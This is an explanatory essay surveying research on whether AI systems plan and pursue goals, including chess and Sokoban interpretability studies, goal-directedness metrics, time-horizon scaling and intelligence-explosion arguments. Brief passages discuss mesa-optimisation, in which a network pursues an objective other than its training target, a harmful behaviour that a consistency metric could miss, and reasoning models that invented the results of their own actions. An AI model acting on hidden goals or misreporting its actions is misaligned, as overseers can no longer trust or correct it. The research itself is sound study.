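*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good at many multi-step tasks must contain an accurate model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the chance of moving to any given state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and doesn't randomise.

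A goal in this setting is an ordered list of things to bring about, such as "reach the bridge, then be across it at the next step", or a choice between several such lists. The length of the longest list is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ (delta) is its failure rate. An outsider can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, just by giving the agent goals and seeing what it does, with an error of at most

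√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a taxi that tries the drawbridge gets straight across with probability 0.7 and otherwise has to wait. Its goal is to make ten crossings and win a bet that it chooses at the start. Turning left is a bet that at most six crossings will be quick, and turning right is a bet that seven or more will be. The second bet has a 65% chance of winning, so a competent taxi turns right. If the dividing line moves up by one, so that turning left wins with up to seven quick crossings, turning left has a 62% chance of winning and the taxi does that instead. Its choice changes at seven crossings out of ten, so an onlooker who has never seen the bridge can estimate the probability of a quick crossing at 0.7.

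Longer goals pin the probability down more tightly. For this bridge, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals a thousand steps deep must therefore encode the bridge quite accurately. It can still encode very rare events poorly, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a probability of one in a million.

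Unlike the figure of 17.5 bits, the theorem does more than restate success. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues note that this may be possible even when the choices are purely random. Their method recovers the probabilities of the actual environment, which the agent could have got wrong. They also distinguish their theorem from the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which is often cited as proof that a good controller must model what it controls. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

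The result doesn't cover agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that, for such agents, no procedure can extract a useful bound on the probabilities. A thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature therefore needs no model of the room.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. A card listing the turns to one destination contains no travel times, but a patient reader could work out how the roads behave from a stack of cards covering every multi-step errand. A driver using the stack would still only look up the next turn. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this difference between containing a model and using it.

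Real agents rarely meet the assumption of competence at every goal, so the researchers tested what happens without it. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing useful. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see everything. For randomising agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between left and right, and then plays as well as possible, wins half the time whatever the bridge is like. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, yet its choices carry no information about the bridge. With δ = 0.1,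 an agent must favour the likelier bet whenever its chance exceeds about 56%, so the taxi's preference would still change at seven crossings. Cifuentes also shows that goals joining only two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof used goals that joined a vast number.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans, a question that bears on an old worry about AI. Training is an optimisation, since it adjusts a network to score well on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the name *mesa-optimisation* to the possibility that worried Filan, that training produces a network that runs an optimisation of its own. Such a network's objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on.

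Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in one pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They gathered about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't foresee the checkmate.

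The network keeps a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board. The alteration strongly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run and let the network finish. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square of the player's *second* move (the rook's square in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

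They also found one way this information reaches the first move. About 1.5 million numbers control how information passes between squares, and setting just one of them to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the player's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

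These experiments followed only one line of play, so they didn't establish that the network compares alternatives as A* does. The researchers also deliberately chose puzzles that favour look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

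A later discovery about Leela matters more for the charge of circularity. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer but the final output was wrong. They repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as usual. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

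Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They altered the numbers in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The training objective didn't cause the problem, since the search that generates the network's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in these positions.

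So a system can look ahead and still fail. That makes look-ahead a candidate for explaining success, unlike optimisation power, which is by definition high whenever the outcome is good. But researchers who find a planning mechanism still can't be sure what the system will do, because something else in the network may override it.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They count a network as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

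The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal numbers, whether and from which direction the player would later step onto each square, and whether and in which direction the player would push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network formed a route that looked promising, then replaced it when it proved impossible.

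To test whether the network followed these plans, the researchers edited them. They designed levels with a short route, which the network took without edits, and a long one. They added the internal pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route after each edit.

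| Layer edited | Player's route: learned patterns | Player's route: random | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random patterns varied widely between sets, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the learned patterns did better in every comparison. Making the network stand still for five steps before its first move also improved the plan the classifiers read. The network began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the point in training when its internal plans became readable.

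Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this type can also be circular. Expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its supposed model of the world comes close to assuming that it has one. The control reduces this risk in Sokoban, because the network could have failed to respond to the learned patterns or responded equally well to random ones. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of examples of the network changing course.

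The chess and Sokoban studies support half of the mesa-optimisation hypothesis, because they show that training can produce a network that looks ahead and, in Sokoban, one that appears to search for a solution. But the researchers tested for plans and future moves, not for an internal objective that differs from the training reward. In Sandmann's forgotten puzzles, a network did depart from what its training would have favoured, though the apparent cause was a cautious habit rather than a different goal.

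### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, so a model that plans should prepare for words it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting a later word from a model's internal numbers doesn't prove that the model plans. We can predict the later output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 without supposing that it plans. To call something planning, they require an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

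In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than the more common "a". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably, getting more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The two smallest always wrote "a".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for internal features that represented the planned word. Switching these off made the models worse at the "an" cases they had got right, and multiplying their strength by five greatly improved performance on those they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because a model can write the usual article without planning. Strengthening the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have a weak form of the same mechanism.

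The evidence for planning over longer stretches of text is weaker. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, planned the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line of verse that led to it. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it. The Qwen-3 models tested are small by 2026 standards, and planning increased with size among them, so the results are a poor guide to the limits of larger models.

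### Ability and effort

A third way out of the circle is to measure what a system can do separately from what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does this by scoring goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Tom Everitt and his co-authors tested this with toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%, so it should take several. In a separate task, the researchers first recorded each model's errors in estimating one block's height. They then used those errors to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower and predict how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it could.

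Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. A tower of two random blocks averages 16 centimetres. If the simulation predicts 17.8 and the model's towers average 17.2, its score is (17.2 − 16) ÷ (17.8 − 16) = 0.67.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Here the researchers separately tested how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it could evaluate one, and how well it could pick the best. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurement.

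The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. The researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions, and the companies have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

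The method avoids circularity by predicting performance on some tasks from performance on others. Two models can build equally good towers even if one measures badly but tries hard and the other measures well but stops early. However, the estimate of ability also comes from performance, so if a model is equally careless when height estimation is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort. Combining several tasks may also be a separate ability, in which case a model that stops measuring too soon could be trying as hard as it can. The researchers argue that their scores reflect more than a decline in performance as the text grows longer, but that doesn't rule out other difficulties with combining tasks.

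### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question from the side of failure. They ask whether an AI system that does the wrong thing is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or is simply erratic. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

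The squared-error version of the measure is easy to calculate by hand. For a question with four options, of which A is right, each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, averaged over all attempts.

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
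| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficult questions take more reasoning, but difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, which remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The two groups of attempts were about equally accurate.

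The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget or combining several answers reduced error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

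The measurements support the claim about variance better than the claim about goals. A route planner whose map still includes a closed bridge recommends the same wrong route every time, so all its error is bias, although nothing is wrong with its objective. A tourist who heads for the same restaurant every evening but takes a different wrong turn each time makes inconsistent errors while pursuing a constant goal.

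The model in the last row of the table always fails in the same direction, yet it scores 0.9, because failures that happen only one time in ten count mostly as variance. This is a problem for safety, because a system that rarely but deliberately did the same harmful thing would look incoherent by this measure. In the squared-error version, a falling error rate can also raise the score by itself, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the failures have become more random.

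*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published a month later, offers another explanation for some mistakes. A language model had to reach a goal square on a grid. It did worse as the task got harder, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. Its internal states contained a coarse map of roughly where the agent and the goal were, and its actions broadly fitted that map. The model may therefore have made some of its errors while pursuing the right square, because it had a poor idea of where that square was. Neither a success score nor a consistency score would reveal this.

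### Why the driver was quick

Only the reply from mechanism removes the circularity completely. Researchers can detect look-ahead in a network without knowing whether its final move was right, and can change the outcome by interfering with that look-ahead. The driver in the ten-by-ten city succeeded because her app had accurate travel times and discarded slower ways of reaching each junction until one route was left. The 17.5 bits measure how unusual her result was, and so how much there is to explain, but not what caused it.

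Explaining success by a system's internal mechanism has two drawbacks. Optimisation power is no longer part of the explanation, and researchers must find the mechanism again in each kind of system. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on one chess network. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a second game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. When nobody can inspect a system's internals, prediction is still the best available test, provided the observer infers the goal from some of the behaviour and checks it against the rest.

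## How success grows with more search

Researchers who know how a system finds its results can estimate how much a faster computer will improve them. Doubling the search effort can turn near-certain failure into likely success in one system and make no difference in another.

### One bit per doubling

The crudest search draws routes at random and keeps the best. With n draws from a very large outcome space, its average optimisation power in bits is

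H(n) ÷ ln 2, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

That is 1.4 bits for one draw, 10.8 for a thousand and 20.8 for a million. Beyond the first few draws, each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit.

The formula follows from the odds that a random draw scores well, which are 1 in 2 for at least 1 bit, 1 in 4 for at least 2 bits and 1 in 8 for at least 3. Light bulb lifetimes follow the same pattern if a bulb's chance of failing doesn't depend on its age, so the best of n scores behaves like the lifetime of the last surviving bulb out of n. If a bulb lasts a year on average, the first failure among n bulbs comes after an average of 1/n years. The next takes another 1/(n − 1) years on average, because one fewer bulb is burning, and so on until the last bulb, which takes one more year. These waits add up to H(n), and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 converts the total to bits.

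Each extra bit of optimisation power doubles the total number of draws needed. In the ten-by-ten city, blind sampling needs 184,756 draws on average to find the fastest route, while the planner needs only the travel times of 220 road segments.

Searching a thousand times as many options adds about 10 bits of optimisation power, but how much the result improves depends on how the options are distributed. Suppose the routes across a large region take 60 minutes on average, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The best of a thousand random routes takes about 44 minutes and the best of a million about 36, so the first thousandfold increase saves about 16 minutes and the second about 8. Business ideas may have a much longer tail. If one idea in four is worth at least twice the minimum, one in 16 at least four times, and so on, the one-in-a-thousand idea is worth about 32 times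 the minimum and the one-in-a-million idea 1,000 times.

### Looking further ahead

A program that solves puzzles has to examine sequences of moves. If it considers b moves at each position, there are b^d sequences of d moves. The average number it has to consider is its *effective branching factor*, and a good heuristic lowers it by ruling out unpromising moves. With a budget of N positions, the program can look ahead

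d = log N ÷ log b

moves. For a budget of a million positions, this gives:

| Effective branching factor | Moves ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6 |
| 2.5 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 19.9 |
| 1.5 | 34.1 |
| 1.1 | 145 |

At a branching factor of 3, doubling the computer's speed adds only 0.63 of a move. Looking 19.9 moves ahead without better guidance would require the program to examine 3.2 billion positions. Using a heuristic to cut the factor from 3 to 2 therefore helps as much as making the computer about 3,200 times as fast. The gains grow as the factor approaches 1, provided the heuristic doesn't rule out the moves that lead to the solution.

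On a single puzzle, steady improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. If the solution is 15 moves away, the program might still fail after the factor drops from 3 to 2.6, then succeed when it reaches 2.5. But on a thousand puzzles with solutions of different lengths, the share solved would rise gradually, because each puzzle has its own threshold.

### A hundred steps in a row

Some jobs succeed only if every step does. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ.

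| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

When the failure rate per step falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, single-step reliability rises by nine percentage points and then by only 0.9. But the success rate on 100-step jobs rises from almost zero to more than a third, and then to about 90%. The job length at which success is as likely as failure grows about tenfold each time, because it depends on the failure rate, which falls tenfold.

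Fixing mistakes can achieve the same gain as making fewer of them. A system that gets 10% of its steps wrong, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, ends up with 99% of its steps right. This raises its success rate on 100-step jobs from 0.003% to 37%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. Suppose a system gets every step right in nine jobs out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. Its reliability per step is also 90%, but it completes 90% of jobs, however long they are.

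### When there is nothing left to find

In the ten-by-ten city, 184,756 random draws have a 63% chance of including the fastest route, and a million have a 99.6% chance. Once the fastest route has turned up, further draws can't raise the score. The formula gives 20.8 bits for a million draws, but the highest possible score in this city is 17.5 bits.

More search becomes useful again if new options enter the outcome space. Suppose the city opens a diagonal avenue that creates 1,000 new routes, all faster than the old fastest. If a driver keeps taking the old fastest route, it now ranks 1,001st out of 185,756, and her score falls from 17.5 bits to 7.5, although her trip takes as long as before. A planner with an updated map can find the new fastest route, but the extra speed is due to the new avenue.

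### From random to perfect play

Board games allow a cleaner measurement because researchers can vary the computation and the difficulty separately. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself and uses tree search to choose moves. He wanted to know whether performance would jump at some amount of computation, which might mean that a network had learned a key insight.

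He found no jumps. On each board, the best networks played no better than chance until they had a minimum amount of training computation. Their Elo ratings then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play. Elo ratings translate into chances of winning by the formula

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones.

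Jones noticed that a network with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of their games of Hex. Blind sampling would give the same result. If one player draws n random numbers, the other draws 2n, and the highest number wins, each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two thirds of the time. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence, and it is only approximate. A tenfold advantage gives a 91% chance of winning the sampling game but 95% in Hex, where it is worth 500 Elo points. Hex networks therefore seem to gain somewhat more from computation than blind sampling would.

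Searching a larger tree during play also helped, and ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much of this search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a formula to part of Jones's curve for search during play and accurately predicted the rest. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a regular relation between training computation and Elo in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't limited to Hex.

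Even this smooth improvement looks abrupt if you record only wins against one fixed opponent. On the straight part of Jones's curve, a network's win rate rises from 5% with a tenth of its opponent's computation to 95% with ten times its opponent's.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models seemed to behave differently. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, such as multi-step reasoning, as absent in smaller models and appearing suddenly once size or computation passes a threshold (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

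Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist. As with chained steps, the probabilities multiply. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all are right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time scores 0.6%, one at 80% scores 11%, and one at 95% scores 60%.

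Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions as their training progressed. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and the probability that the model assigned to the correct choice, which can change gradually. Both began to improve only when the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

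In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed between runs. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. If a larger model is more likely to land in the higher-scoring cluster, the average over many seeds can rise smoothly with model size while each model either learns the skill or doesn't.

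*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across many tasks. Under that test, four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing an emergent ability, even though the last step is clearly a jump. The total gain of 85 points is 8.5 times the median step of 10 points, which is below the test's threshold.

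Schaeffer and colleagues explain how smooth improvement can look sudden, but their argument doesn't make all-or-nothing marking a mistake. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of measure also depends on what it means to master a task. Someone who gets nine of the ten digits in a phone number right still reaches the wrong person, so the jump from 11% to 60% is real for her.

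### More attempts at the same question

Developers can also use more computation when running a finished model, such as by having it answer a question many times and choosing one answer. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites evidence that performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. This resembles blind sampling, which gains one bit of optimisation power each time the number of samples doubles. The survey also cites a proof that, when answers compete in a tournament, the chance of failure falls as a power of the amount of computation. But it finds no general law, because methods differ and results depend on the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the feedback.

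Progress can be much slower when questions differ in difficulty. If every question had a 50% chance of a right answer per attempt, nine attempts would all fail only 0.2% of the time. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. The first few attempts solve most of the easy questions, so most later ones go to questions that the model rarely gets right. Search also depends on recognising a right answer, which is easier when the answer is code that can be tested than when it is legal advice.

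Data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggest a firmer limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how a GPT-5 agent performed on software tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Choosing the best of many attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about two thirds. To go higher, the agent would have to solve tasks it had always failed, although METR usually makes only six attempts per task and could miss a small chance of success.

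### The half-life of an AI agent

METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. The length is the human expert's time, and the agent itself usually works several times faster. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is

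2^(−t ÷ h)

where h is its 50% horizon. This is the chained-steps formula with very small steps, and it is also how radioactive atoms decay, so Ord called h the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's formula implies these horizons at higher reliability:

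| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

METR's own estimate for the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data. The formula also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days), because halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both horizons.

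People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%, so the gap is much wider than he thought. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different abilities.

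In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, which amounts to

2^(−(t ÷ h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model, while k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For agents and people with the same 50% horizon, these values give:

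| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

METR's preferred curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but its 99% horizon, the length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability, is twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows what that length is.

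The value of k may not describe what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Given the one-hour result, a single constant failure rate would predict only 4% success on four-hour tasks, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that changes during the task.

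Repeated attempts at the same task help test whether an AI agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant within each task, two attempts at the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task does. If the rate falls, double successes should be rarer. In an earlier version of METR's data, Zhao found that they were more common for all five frontier models, which is evidence against a rate that stays constant or steadily falls. In the newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times used to measure task length. The comparison also assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, attempts may agree only because human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI agent. Testing the same task at several lengths would help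 to settle this.

### Hours, points and percentages

The time horizons METR measures for AI agents have grown exponentially. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year. Each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

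The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows much steadier growth. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. In theory, ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the statistical model that combines the benchmarks.

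The two pictures are compatible. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows about sevenfold each year. The table shows success rates, calculated with Ord's half-life model, for an imaginary series of agents that starts with a one-hour horizon and improves at this pace.

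| Year | Points gained on the index | 50% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | practically 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 7 hours | 2% |
| 2 | 28 | 49 hours | 56% |
| 3 | 42 | 338 hours | 92% |

The horizon grows by 6 hours in the first year and 289 in the third, while the index gains 14 points every year. For an employer with 40-hour tasks, almost all the change comes in the second and third years, with little left to gain after that. The agents and their rate of improvement are the same in every column. When Epoch AI compares the two measures, it takes the logarithm of METR's horizon, which turns exponential growth into a roughly straight line.

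A change of pace still shows after taking logarithms. The highest index score among models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year, less than half the rate for the reasoning models that followed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. Because both scales show an acceleration, it is less likely to be an artefact of either one. The agreement isn't conclusive, because benchmark developers were also introducing harder reasoning tests around that time, and both measures depend on which tests they include.

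A better way to ask how sudden progress is would be to choose a task that matters and measure how long agents take to go from rarely completing it to almost always completing it. On Ord's half-life model, raising success from 5% to 95% requires the horizon to grow 58-fold, however long the task is. With Hamilton's k of 0.6, it requires 880-fold growth. The time needed would be:

| | Horizon grows 3.3-fold a year | Horizon grows tenfold a year |
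|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 41 months | 21 months |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 68 months | 35 months |

By this measure, progress on tasks of any given length takes years, even at the faster rate. The estimates assume a constant growth rate, which may change if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

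## The argument from self-improvement

Hub labels made route planners almost four million times faster, but people did all of the design work, and a faster planner didn't make them better at it. An AI system that can do AI research is different, because each improvement to the system also makes it better at finding the next one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

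Yudkowsky developed the argument in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that each optimiser so far has stayed roughly constant while improving something other than itself. Natural selection built brains, and brains built knowledge and tools, but brains didn't redesign natural selection, and tools have barely changed the design of brains. A program that rewrote its own code would instead improve the optimiser itself. Yudkowsky expected the improvements either to peter out quickly or to grow explosively, because steady growth would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

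He compared the loop to a nuclear reactor, in which each fission releases neutrons that cause k further fissions on average. If k is 0.6, a hundred fissions cause 60 more, then 36, and the chain dies out after about 250 fissions in all. If k is above 1, the reaction grows without outside help. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, k reached only 1.0006, but that was enough to double the reaction rate every two minutes.

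Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the comparison as an economic question about how much extra thinking a system gets back when it invests its thinking in giving itself faster computers or better algorithms. Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write down a curve for this return, so that historical evidence could prove some of the curves wrong. Part of his own evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and the later gains don't seem to have taken natural selection much longer than the earlier ones, which suggests that improvements weren't rapidly getting harder to find. But selection for intelligence may have become stronger over that time, in which case improvements could have become harder to find and still arrived at the same pace.

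### Effort divided by recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

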